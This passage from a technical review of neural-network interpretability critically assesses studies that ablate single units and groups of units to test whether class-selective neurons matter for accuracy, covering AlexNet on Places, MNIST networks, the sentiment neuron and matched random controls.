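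One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on the class "youth hostel" and by 15 points on "bedroom". Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points, and accuracy also fell on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

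Zhou and colleagues summarise the effect of removing a unit by the maximum class accuracy drop, the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. Noise inflates this maximum, as it does a unit's highest class mean. Suppose removing a unit turned a random 1% of the images from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy would stay the same, but the worst-hit of the 365 classes in Places, with 200 test images each, would typically lose about 3 points. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of 50 images each, the worst-hit class would typically lose 6 or 8 points. Drops of 23 and 50 points in Places are far too large to explain this way, but a drop of 6 points in ImageNet could come from noise alone.

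The signs of the correlations between selectivity and damage are easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues report a positive correlation between selectivity and overall accuracy drop, which they take to show that removing more selective units does less overall damage. This makes sense only if they recorded each drop as a negative number, such as −0.2 for a fall of 0.2 points. By the same convention, the negative correlation they report between selectivity and maximum class accuracy drop means that removing more selective units does more damage to the class that loses the most accuracy.

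Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by Morcos and colleagues, report that second correlation as about −0.22, or +0.22 if damage is counted as positive, and call it significant but relatively weak. Zhou and colleagues describe the relationship as particularly strong, but a rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks. Barrett and colleagues write that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, while many were unimportant.

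The maximum drop also doesn't show which class lost accuracy. A unit selective for bedrooms would count in favour of the hypothesis even if removing it reduced accuracy only on waterfalls. To address this, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, based on the unit's selectivity for every class. They trained AlexNet on Places five times from different random starts, fitted a simple classifier to the units in the last convolutional layer of three of the networks, and tested it on the other two.

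The classifier was right for 38.08% of the units. Predictions based on the correlation between a unit's activation and the probability that the network gave to each class were right for 38.28%. Predictions based on how well the unit's active regions matched 1,198 visual concepts marked by people were right for 38.67%. Averaging all three predictions gave 39.06%. The layer has 256 units, so the test covered 512, and these percentages correspond to 195, 196, 198 and 200 correct predictions. The differences are too small to favour any one method.

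Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so a unit's responses clearly carry information about which class its removal damages most. A fairer baseline would always guess the class that most often has the largest drop, but Zhou and colleagues don't report that baseline's accuracy. The classifier could also learn indirect links, such as that removing bedroom units mostly damages recognition of youth hostels, so the result doesn't mean that 38% of units did the most damage to their own preferred class.

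### The random-rotation control

Removing anything from a layer may damage some class more than others. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing single units with removing random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated the result back.

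For example, suppose a layer has only two units, with activations of 4 and 0 on some image. A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into 2.83 and −2.83. Setting the first to zero and rotating back gives activations of 2 and −2. The ablation has removed half of the first unit's response and given the second a negative value, which a ReLU unit can't normally have. In a layer of 256 units, removing a random direction usually subtracts a small amount from many units.

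Removing real units caused larger maximum class drops than removing random directions in both AlexNet and ResNet-18. It also did more overall damage, but the difference was tiny. The gap isn't due to real units being more active on average, because a rotation preserves the layer's total squared activation and therefore the average per direction.

The control therefore gives good evidence that single units are more class-specific than arbitrary combinations. It is weaker evidence against the rival hypothesis of Leavitt and Morcos, which concerns well-chosen combinations. Removing a direction chosen to separate bedrooms from all other scenes might harm bedroom classification more than removing any single unit, and a random direction is very unlikely to come close to that direction.

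### Overall damage and damage to one class

The overall accuracy drop is a weighted average of the class accuracy drops:

overall drop = sum over all classes of (share of the test images in the class) × (accuracy drop on the class)

With ten equally common digits, losing 20 points of accuracy on one digit and none on the others lowers overall accuracy by 2 points. With 365 equally common scenes, losing 50 points on one scene lowers it by only 0.14 points. The losses of 23 and 15 points from removing the bed unit together account for 0.10 points, about half of the net overall drop.

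When classes differ in size, the overall figure also depends on which class the model does worse on. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes tests that removed groups of units selective for the role a phrase plays in a sentence. "Theme" made up 55.8% of the test cases and "location" 5.6%, so a drop in performance on themes changes the average about ten times as much as the same drop on locations. The paper therefore warns that its overall results may not match the effects on individual roles.

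Averaging over many classes explains why the overall drops are small, but not why selectivity correlates in opposite directions with the overall drop and the maximum class drop. If each unit damaged only one of the 365 scenes, its overall drop would be its maximum class drop divided by 365. The two measures would then rank the units identically and have the same correlation with selectivity.

The rankings differ because some units do slight damage to many classes. Three invented units in a digit classifier show how this works:

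| Unit removed | Class accuracy drops (points) | Overall drop | Maximum class drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 on 7s, 0 on the others | 2.0 | 20 |
| E | 3 on every digit | 3.0 | 3 |
| F | 6 on 4s, −5 on 9s, 0 on the others | 0.1 | 6 |

Removing unit E causes the largest overall drop in accuracy but the smallest maximum drop for any one digit. If unselective units tend to be like E and selective ones like D, selectivity will correlate negatively with the overall drop and positively with the maximum class drop. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet, so their results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues.

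The same explanation may not account for the weak correlation on MNIST. With only ten classes, a 50-point loss on one digit would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, so an overall measure should have revealed selective units that were crucial for a single digit. Many selective units could be removed individually with hardly any loss of accuracy, perhaps because other units carried the same information. Zhou and colleagues tested only photographs in 365 or 1,000 classes, so their results can't show whether the explanation holds for digits.

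*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* measured both sides on MNIST, using a network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units. To show how specific the damage was to one digit, Meyes and colleagues (2020) applied the formula of the selectivity index to the class accuracy drops:

ablation effect selectivity = (largest drop − average of the other drops) / (largest drop + average of the other drops)

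This gives 1.0 for unit D and 0 for unit E, but it has the same faults as the selectivity index. A unit also scores 1.0 if removing it lowers accuracy on sevens by 0.1 points and changes nothing else, and unit F scores 1.2 because removing it improves accuracy on one digit. The study concludes that neither the size of a unit's activation, its selectivity, nor the damage from removing it is enough on its own to show how important the unit is. Reporting all ten class accuracy drops avoids these problems and takes little space.

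### Weight size as a predictor

If selectivity is a poor guide to damage, something else may be a better one. Engineers who shrink networks by deleting units often use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights:

L1 norm = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Barrett and colleagues describe the L1 norm as one of the best known signals of a feature map's importance. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with a larger L1 norm tended to do more damage, both overall and to the worst-hit class. Of the four properties they tested, only the L1 norm showed this pattern on both measures.

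Morcos and colleagues checked selectivity indirectly by comparing it with the L1 norm. They reasoned that if both were good predictors of the damage from removing a unit, the two should correlate. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. This is only weak evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor, because two good predictors can be uncorrelated. For instance, height and age could both predict weight in a group of children chosen so that height and age were uncorrelated.

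Like the raw margin, the L1 norm depends on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit. Larger incoming weights raise the norm, but smaller outgoing weights can cancel the effect on the network. In a layer with batch normalisation, the outgoing weights don't need to change, because the normalisation cancels the increase. The norm can therefore be useful only to the extent that training gives units comparable scales.

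Meyes and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test to compare the distribution of each unit's 784 incoming weights before and after training in their small MNIST network. The more the distribution had changed, the more damage removing the unit tended to do. For the four units whose removal did the least damage, the distribution had not changed significantly. The relationship also held on average across 400 units from 20 further networks with different random starts. Unlike the selectivity index, this measure can be computed without test images.

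Chen and colleagues tested whether a weight's size predicts its importance, using three convolutional networks (LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) with CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In one test, they set one weight at a time to zero, ranked the weights by the resulting loss of accuracy, and compared this ranking with one by absolute size. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth whose removal reduced accuracy most. Unrelated rankings would give an overlap of 10%, so size predicts importance better than chance, but it misses most of the weights that ranked as important.

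The ranking by damage is probably unreliable, though. The CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.017 percentage points. ResNet-18 has millions of weights, and removing one rarely changes more than a few answers, so many weights must have tied in the ranking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are close to noise in large networks and consider the overlap result most reliable for LeNet-5.

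Changing many weights at once produced much clearer differences. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding a small constant to the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 45.2 points, compared with 6.3 points for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights by a constant lowered accuracy by 74.4 and 5.1 points respectively, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of large weights because multiplication changes them the most.

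Chen and colleagues also removed a tenth of the weights at a time and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one containing the largest weights. Within that tenth, the lasting damage in the two ResNets came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The size of the damage is uncertain because the abstract puts accuracy 10–20% below its original level, while the results section describes a fall to chance level for both ResNets on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues give no estimates of variation between runs.

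These results are consistent with the L1 norm being useful for whole units. A hidden unit has many incoming weights, so its norm can be large even if most of them are individually unimportant.

Neither a unit's incoming weights nor its selectivity reflects how later layers use its output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) compared several measures with the effect of ablation in a convolutional network that scored the sentiment of short texts. Across 100 test sentences, the size of a filter's activation correlated with the effect of removing it at only 0.19. Multiplying the activation by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that activation, raised the correlation to 0.99.

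The paper calls this high figure somewhat artificial. If the output changes in proportion to a unit's activation, the product of activation and gradient equals the effect of setting the unit to zero, so the two measures must agree. The comparison still shows why activation alone is a poor guide, since a strongly active unit has little effect if the later layers give it little weight.

### The sentiment neuron

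The best-known dispute over a single unit concerns a sentiment unit in a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fed the network's final state after each review to a simple classifier that judged whether the review was positive or negative. One unit tracked sentiment closely, even though the network had never received sentiment labels.

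On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this one unit gave 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment, and OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), made the same claim. But the two accuracies don't show this, because the other 4,095 units could contain much of the same information, in which case adding them to the classifier would improve it very little.

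In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the claim by deleting the unit from the classifier's input and retraining the classifier. The table shows accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Input to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
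| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered the score by less than 0.7 points on every collection and made almost no difference on the first, so the other units contained enough information to judge sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the first collection, each using 100 units chosen at random, and most scored higher than the sentiment unit alone. Because each classifier used 100 units, the result doesn't show that the sentiment unit is ordinary, but it does rule out the claim that nearly all the information is in a single unit.

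Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after removing the unit, so it could learn to use the remaining units instead. Ablation would have kept the original classifier and set the unit to zero. Accuracy might then have fallen sharply, because that classifier gave the unit a large weight. Their result shows that a classifier can do without the unit, but the original classifier may still have used it.

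Radford and colleagues had also fixed the unit's value while the language model generated text. At 1, the model wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly negative ones, though some contained positive sentences. This is good evidence that the unit influences the output, but it doesn't show that the unit is necessary for expressing sentiment, because other units might be able to produce the same effect. Testing that would require fixing the unit at a neutral value instead of an extreme one.

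Later research on larger language models looked for sentiment in weighted combinations of units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in a model's activations captures most of the distinction between positive and negative text across a range of tasks. Intervening on that direction affected the models' performance on artificial tasks and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

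## Scoring and removing groups of units

Removing one unit may do little damage if other units carry the same information, which is probably true of many digit units. Researchers can instead score and remove units in groups, but they then have to decide which units belong together and which other group to compare them with.

### Forming groups

The simplest method puts all units with the same preferred digit into one group, which divides a layer into at most ten groups. Every live unit belongs to a group, even one like unit C, which responds equally to 4s and 9s. Dead units have no preferred digit, so they are not in any group.

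Another method, which requires no labels, groups units whose activations rise and fall together. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* used a version of this method that places each unit on a two-dimensional map so that units with similar columns in the activation table lie close together.

Both methods can put units that carry the same information in different groups. For example, a unit that is silent only on sevens is as informative as unit B, which responds most strongly to sevens. But its correlation with B is −1, and its preferred digit is not 7.

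A designer can also fix the groups before training. *Mutual information minimization enhances noise robustness and induces fault containment* (Tomoda and Yamaguti, 2026) splits a layer of 100 hidden units into two halves and penalises any information the halves share.

### Scoring a group

To score a group as if it were one unit, we pool its activations into a single number for each image. For activations a₁ to aₘ, the usual choices are:

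mean = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m

maximum = the largest of a₁, a₂, …, aₘ

norm = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₘ²)

The pooled values form a new column in the activation table, and any unit score can then be applied to it. However, pooling can create a preference that no member has, or hide one that the group does have. Two invented pairs show both effects, with equal numbers of each digit:

- **P and Q.** P gives 2.0 on every 4 and 9, Q gives 2.0 on every 4 and 6, and both give 0 otherwise.
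- **R and S.** R gives 2.0 on half the sevens and 0 on the other half, and S does the reverse. Both give 1.0 on every other digit.

| Pair and score | Each unit alone | Mean | Maximum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q, selectivity index | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| P and Q, preferred-class margin | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| R and S, selectivity index | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| R and S, preferred-class margin | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.59 |

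The mean activation of units P and Q distinguishes 4s from the other digits, although neither unit does so alone. Their maximum activation is the same on 4s, 6s and 9s, so it cannot separate these three digits. For units R and S, the maximum distinguishes 7s but the mean does not.

If no activation is negative, taking the mean of a group's activations can't give a higher selectivity index than that of the group's most selective member, because the pooled index for a digit is a weighted average of the members' indices for that digit. Taking the maximum or the norm can give a higher index, as R and S show.

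Pooling can also hide selectivity. Suppose ten units each give 1.0 on a different digit and 0 on the rest. Each has an index of 1.0, and together they identify every digit, but their mean, maximum and norm are the same on every image, so the group's index is 0. A pooled score therefore measures only whether a group prefers one digit. Training a simple classifier on all the group's activations would be a better test of how much information the group carries.

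On the other hand, pooling can show that several weak detectors together cover a class. Suppose ten units resemble unit A, but each responds to a different ten of the hundred sevens. At perfect precision, each unit has a recall of 0.10, while the maximum of their activations has a recall of 1.0. The six lamp units that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found could likewise each respond to different lamps.

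Two precautions apply to all three ways of pooling. The first is to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before pooling. The scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary, so a unit with large activations can otherwise dominate the pooled value. The second is to score a group on different images from those used to form it. In a layer of 512 noise units, about 51 would have 7 as their preferred digit by chance. Pooling them keeps the chance inflation of their means on sevens but cancels most of the other random variation, so the pooled preference for sevens would be more than ten standard errors. This preference would disappear on new images.

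### Redundancy and synergy

Amjad and colleagues point out that single-unit scores are misleading for duplicate units and for pairs of units that determine the class only together.

To work out what ablation would do in each case, suppose there are two equally common classes, X and Y, and each unit outputs either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The duplicate units are both on for every image of X and off for every image of Y, and the network answers X if at least one of them is on. In the other pair, each unit is on for half the images of each class, and the class is X when exactly one of the two is on, a rule called exclusive or.

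| | Duplicate units | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index of each unit | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mutual information of each unit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information of the pair | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Accuracy drop when either unit is removed | 0 points | 50 points |
| Accuracy drop when both are removed | 50 points | 50 points |

The duplicates have the highest possible selectivity, but removing either one does not lower accuracy because their information is redundant, meaning that each unit carries it. The exclusive-or units have no selectivity, yet removing either one lowers accuracy to chance because their information is synergistic, or available only from the units in combination.

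Partial information decomposition splits a layer's information into redundant, synergistic and unique parts. But it requires calculations for every subset of units, and a layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets. Ablating selected groups is a way to look for the same effects with less computation.

### Removing pairs

Pairwise ablation compares the damage from removing two units together with the damage from removing each one alone:

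interaction = drop for both − drop for the first − drop for the second

This is +50 points for the duplicates and −50 for the exclusive-or pair. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs, so testing all of them is still practical on MNIST.

Amjad and colleagues summarize a 2019 study in which Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from an MNIST network with two hidden layers. Removing both units often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, which suggests that the units partly compensated for each other. The single removals serve as the control, so the test doesn't need random pairs.

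A negative interaction is harder to interpret because accuracy can't fall below zero. In the small network of Meyes and colleagues, removing units 12, 3, 20 and 19 one at a time lowers accuracy by a total of 96.1 points, which is more than the network's original accuracy of 94.64%. Removing all four together must therefore lower accuracy by less than that total, whether or not the units work together. Measuring the loss instead of the accuracy avoids this limit.

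### Removing units in order of their scores

Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units in order of a score:

1. Score each unit on images held out from training.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring unit, then the two lowest, and so on, measuring test accuracy each time.
3. Start again with the intact network and remove the highest-scoring units first.
4. Repeat with units in random order as a control.

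If the score tracks importance, removing low-scoring units first should do less damage than random removal, and removing high-scoring units first should do more.

The group tested fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The MNIST networks and the main FashionMNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers. For each combination of settings, the group trained 50 networks from different random starts on MNIST or FashionMNIST, or 35 on CIFAR-10. They scored units by mutual information, KL selectivity and activation entropy, which doesn't use the class labels. They divided activations into only two bins, so for ReLU units all three scores depend on whether a unit is active, not how strongly.

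When the units of both hidden layers were ranked together, the scores were poor predictors of a unit's importance. In MNIST networks trained with weight decay, removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy gave an accuracy only 0.19 points different from removing 101 random units. In MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the 101 lowest-entropy units left accuracy 51.2 points lower than random removal did. KL selectivity did no better. In FashionMNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the 125 least selective units gave an accuracy only 0.3 points different from random removal.

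The large failure happened because scores tend to rise from one layer to the next. In the MNIST networks with dropout, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit. Ranking both layers together therefore removed almost all of the first layer before any of the second, which left the second layer with very little input. Random removal would have taken about half of each layer.

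The results changed when the researchers ranked the units in each layer separately. The table compares accuracy after removing 80 of the 100 first-layer units by rank with accuracy after removing 80 at random.

| Network | Score used for ranking | Lowest scores removed | Highest scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | Mutual information | 21.9 points better | 47.4 points worse |
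| MNIST, sigmoid, weight decay | Mutual information | 10 points better | 11 points worse |
| FashionMNIST, ReLU, weight decay | KL selectivity | 15.2 points better | 30.7 points worse |

(For the sigmoid networks, Amjad and colleagues replaced activations with their means instead of zero.)

In these first layers, units with more class information or higher selectivity were more important as a group. The order of removal made no clear difference in the second layer on MNIST, where removing the 50 lowest-ranked units did almost no damage. Amjad and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the scores in that layer were too high for many of its units to be inactive or irrelevant.

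There were several exceptions. In FashionMNIST networks with only 20 units per hidden layer and dropout, removing the most selective first-layer units did less damage than random removal. Amjad and colleagues suggest that such a small layer needs units that each carry information about several classes. In networks trained with both dropout and batch normalisation, the order of removal mattered much less. Setting sigmoid units to zero gave inconsistent results. In one case, removing 80 first-layer units with low entropy left accuracy 42.8 points lower than random removal did. A sigmoid unit that is nearly always above 0.5 has low entropy, and setting it to zero removes a large constant input from the next layer, which may explain part of that result.

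On CIFAR-10, the scores were generally good guides in the second to fourth hidden layers, but not in the first. With weight decay, removing first-layer units in ascending or descending order of mutual information or KL selectivity did more damage than removing them at random. Amjad and colleagues suspect synergy, because single units in that layer carried little class information.

In the last hidden layer of one CIFAR-10 network, the 100 highest-scoring of the 500 units were enough for full accuracy. However, the group had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring units to destroy the network's ability to classify. The layer was therefore redundant, because many other units could replace the top 100.

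As in the single-unit tests, dead units score 0 and do no damage when removed, which makes the scores look more predictive than they are. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 units seemed to be active, and removing all the others had a negligible effect. Repeating the test with only live units would show how well the scores rank the units the network uses.

A score of 0 doesn't always mean a unit is dead, though. In another CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the second-layer units had zero entropy, yet removing them reduced accuracy. They must have been active on every image, like unit B, with the useful information in how strongly they responded, which the two bins could not capture.

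### Simpson's paradox

A relationship that holds within each of several groups can reverse when the groups are combined. This is called Simpson's paradox. Six invented units in two layers show how it could affect selectivity:

| Layer | Selectivity index | Accuracy drop when removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 6 points |
| First | 0.2 | 7 points |
| First | 0.3 | 8 points |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 point |
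| Second | 0.7 | 2 points |
| Second | 0.8 | 3 points |

Within each layer, removing a more selective unit does more damage, and the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six units, the correlation is −0.54 because the second layer has higher selectivity but suffers less damage, and this difference between layers outweighs the trend within them.

Amjad and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox explains why their results appear to conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues. The paradox could have hidden a positive relationship on MNIST, where Morcos and colleagues combined two layers. It explains Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result less completely, because the negative correlation persisted within the early layers. Redundancy could account for some of the remaining difference, since Morcos and colleagues removed single feature maps from a convolutional network,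 while Amjad and colleagues removed many units from fully connected ones.

### Groups of digit units

*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* removed random sets of units from one layer of an MNIST network at a time and measured the average drop in accuracy on each digit over repeated draws. Accuracy fell most on 7s and least on 3s. The paper suggests that the network may use more units for 7s or may represent 3s more redundantly. The effect on 2s and 7s was strongest when the removed units came from the last convolutional layer, while the effects on 1s, 8s and 9s were spread more evenly over the three convolutional layers.

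Because the sets were random, these results are only a baseline for testing whether the units that prefer 7 are responsible for recognising 7s. If 7s lose the most accuracy whichever units we remove, a large drop on 7s after removing the 7 group is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

Groups based on preferred class can also differ in size. In a FashionMNIST network of the same design, more than twice as many units preferred one class as preferred another. Removing the larger group would probably do more damage even if its units were no more important individually.

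Gao, Ascoli and Zhao (2021), in *BEAN*, removed digit-selective groups directly. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained to form groups, using a penalty that they based on the neuroscience idea that neurons that fire together become connected. For two units i and j in a layer, it is

penalty = average over all images and pairs of A(i, j) × (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

A(i, j) is large when units i and j have strong connections to the same units in the next layer. The penalty therefore pushes units with similar outgoing connections towards similar activations. A stricter version, BEAN-2, uses the square of A(i, j).

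On MNIST, the penalty produced ten distinct clusters of units in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and each digit activated mainly its own cluster. Gao and colleagues measured the separation between clusters with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each unit lies much closer to its own cluster than to any other. The score was about 0.9 with the penalty and 0.5 without it.

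They then grouped the units by preferred digit, removed one group at a time and recorded the change in accuracy on every digit. Which digits lost accuracy was clearly associated with the removed group's preferred digit in the networks trained with the penalty, especially BEAN-2, but not in the conventionally trained network.

The conventional network served as the control for the effect of training. Gao and colleagues don't report removing random groups of the same size, and they present the results in a chart without giving the size of the drops. Still, the result for the conventional network suggests that removing all the units that prefer a digit need not harm recognition of that digit in particular. The BEAN result shows that training can make recognition of a digit depend specifically on the units that prefer it. It doesn't show that this is common, because the penalty was designed to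 make units with similar connections act together.

Tomoda and Yamaguti used a more complete set of controls in a different task. They trained recurrent networks to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals, Lorenz and Rössler. Every output could use all 100 hidden units, but the penalty on shared information led each half of the layer to specialise in one signal. They called the half that correlated more strongly with a signal its primary half. They removed up to 20 randomly chosen units from one half at a time, and repeated the procedure in networks trained without the penalty.

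The performance measure was R², which is 1 when the output matches the signal exactly and 0 when it is no better than a constant equal to the signal's average. Removing 20 units from the primary half left R² for the Lorenz signal 0.878 lower than removing 20 from the other half. In networks without the penalty, this gap was only 0.043. For the Rössler signal, the gap was 0.211 with the penalty and 0.014 without it.

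Both removals took the same number of units from the same layer, so the number removed cannot explain the gap. But Tomoda and Yamaguti analysed only the networks that performed the task almost perfectly, which were 21 of the 107 trained with the penalty and 36 of the 50 comparison networks. The large gap may therefore not be typical of networks trained with the penalty.

### Groups in image classifiers

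Zhou and colleagues followed their single-unit tests with greedy ablation in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. For each scene class, they found the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most, then kept it removed while choosing the next unit in the same way. Choosing ten of the 256 units this way takes 2,515 trials per class, whereas testing every possible set of ten would take about 3 × 10¹⁷.

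Removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sequences of units made a negligible difference. A small group of units can therefore be important to a class even in a layer with hundreds of others.

Zhou and colleagues chose units by how much damage their removal caused, so this experiment doesn't test selectivity. The random control shows that the choice of units matters, but it doesn't correct for picking the most damaging unit at every step. If they chose the units and measured the drop on the same images, as seems likely, some of the damage may be specific to those images. Choosing units on half the images and measuring the damage on the other half would give a fairer estimate. Greedy ablation can also underestimate the importance of duplicate units, because removing just one of a pair does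 no damage and the procedure may therefore never remove either.

Amjad and colleagues cite a similar result from Bau and colleagues (2020) in VGG-16. Removing four of the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer lowered the detection rate for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing four random feature maps would probably have done much less damage, because random removal had a negligible effect in the AlexNet experiment, although the two networks may differ in their redundancy.

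Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, asked whether selectivity predicts damage better in combination with average activity. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they calculated two quantities from a unit's mean activation on the class and its mean on other classes:

selectivity = mean on the class − mean on other classes

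activity = mean on the class + mean on other classes

The researchers sorted the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each group into four by activity, giving 16 groups of equal size. They removed one of these 16 groups at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing other groups rarely had much effect. The damage varied widely between classes. In AlexNet, removing the most selective and active group from the third convolutional layer made "bookcase" fall by nearly 300 places on average, while no removal made "junco", a kind of bird, fall by more than 60.

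The selectivity index is selectivity divided by activity, as Hayne and colleagues define those terms, so it discards information about activity, which their results suggest is important. For example, a unit with means of 30 and 10 has the same index, 0.5, as a unit with means of 0.3 and 0.1. Setting the first unit to zero changes the next layer's input far more, unless its outgoing weights are correspondingly smaller. This may be one reason the index predicts damage so poorly.

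Hayne and colleagues also found that a group of units can contain information about a class without affecting how well the network identifies it. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify a class from each group's activations. The probes worked well on units that responded much less to the class than to other images, but removing those units had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class.

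The other 15 groups were the controls, so size and layer were the same in every comparison, but activity wasn't. Hayne and colleagues divided each selectivity level by activity separately, so the "most active" units at one level could be much more active than those at another. If a unit's two means differ greatly, at least one of them must be large, so the most selective units would tend to be very active as well. Some of the effect of high selectivity may therefore be due to high activity. In MobileNetV2, highly active groups mattered consistently, even when they weren't the most selective.

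### Groups in audio and language models

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* tested groups of class-specific units in an audio model with 36,864 units. The researchers scored each unit by how unevenly it activated across classes. In a set of emotional speech recordings, removing 22 units shared by the classes "anger" and "happiness" lowered accuracy on both classes and changed it little on the others. Removing the same number of random units had smaller, scattered effects.

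For music, the intact model had 100% accuracy on "classical" and "jazz". Removing the 26 units that the two classes shared improved accuracy on "country" and "pop", while removing random units had no effect. The paper suggests that some of the model's mistakes came from relying too heavily on the shared units. The result shows that these units influence the output, but it isn't evidence that they are needed to recognise classical music or jazz.

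In both tests, the selected units were probably more active than the random ones. The selection first excluded the least active 5% of units, and later kept only those with the highest probability of being active on a class. Some of the difference between removing selected units and removing random ones could therefore be due to the selected units' higher activity rather than their class specificity.

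*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) shows that removing a model's most active units can greatly reduce its accuracy. The researchers ranked units in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with about 1.7 billion parameters, by the absolute size of their output on a given text, without considering selectivity. Removing the 20 top-ranked units in each layer, 0.12% of all the model's units, lowered average accuracy on six standard tests from 60.6% to 37.1%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 0.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units left the average at 60.4%.

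Even if selectivity made no difference, removing a group of selective units could do far more damage than removing a random group, because the selective group might happen to contain a few of these highly active units.

### Matching the random groups

Random groups are a fair control only if they match the selective group in other respects that affect the damage. The most obvious is size, since removing 20 units usually does more harm than removing 10. Dividing the damage by the number of units is not a safe way to correct for size, because units can be redundant. For example, removing one unit of the duplicate pair does no damage, but removing both does 50 points of damage.

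The groups should also come from the same layer. In MNIST networks with ReLU units and dropout, Amjad and colleagues found that removing 80 random units out of 100 from the first hidden layer left accuracy 28.9 points lower than removing 80 out of 100 from the second. If the selective group came mostly from the second layer and the random group from both, the selective units would look unimportant because of their layer.

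Matching for activity prevents a comparison between live units and mostly silent ones. A simple procedure for a group of units that prefer 7 would be:

1. Form the group using half of the test images, and leave out dead units.
2. For each unit in the group, choose a random unit from the same layer that has similar mean activation but prefers another digit.
3. Remove this matched group and record the ten class accuracy drops on the other half of the images.
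4. Repeat with many matched groups.
5. Remove the 7 group and count how many matched groups did at least as much damage to accuracy on 7s.

The images we use to match activity also matter. Suppose a unit gives 2.0 on every 7 and 0 on every other digit. If the ten digits are equally common, its mean is 0.2. A unit that gives 0.2 on every image has the same mean but is only a tenth as active on 7s. If we match activity on 7s instead, we could select a unit that gives 2.0 on every image, and removing it would also disturb the other nine digits. If removing the 7 group lowers accuracy on 7s more than removing either kind of matched group, overall activity and activity on 7s are both less likely explanations. The groups could still differ in the size of their outgoing weights, so these are worth matching too if the layer has enough units.

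Groups that prefer other digits are another useful control. Removing each of the ten groups in turn gives a table of ten groups by ten digits. If the groups matter mainly for their own digits, the largest drop for each digit should come from removing its own group. Comparing the groups' effects on a single digit also accounts for some digits being more fragile than others.

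## Training networks to be more or less selective

Even a well-matched ablation can show only that a trained network relies on its selective units, not that it had to learn them. To test whether networks need to learn selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to be more or less selective and compared their accuracy.

### The selectivity penalty

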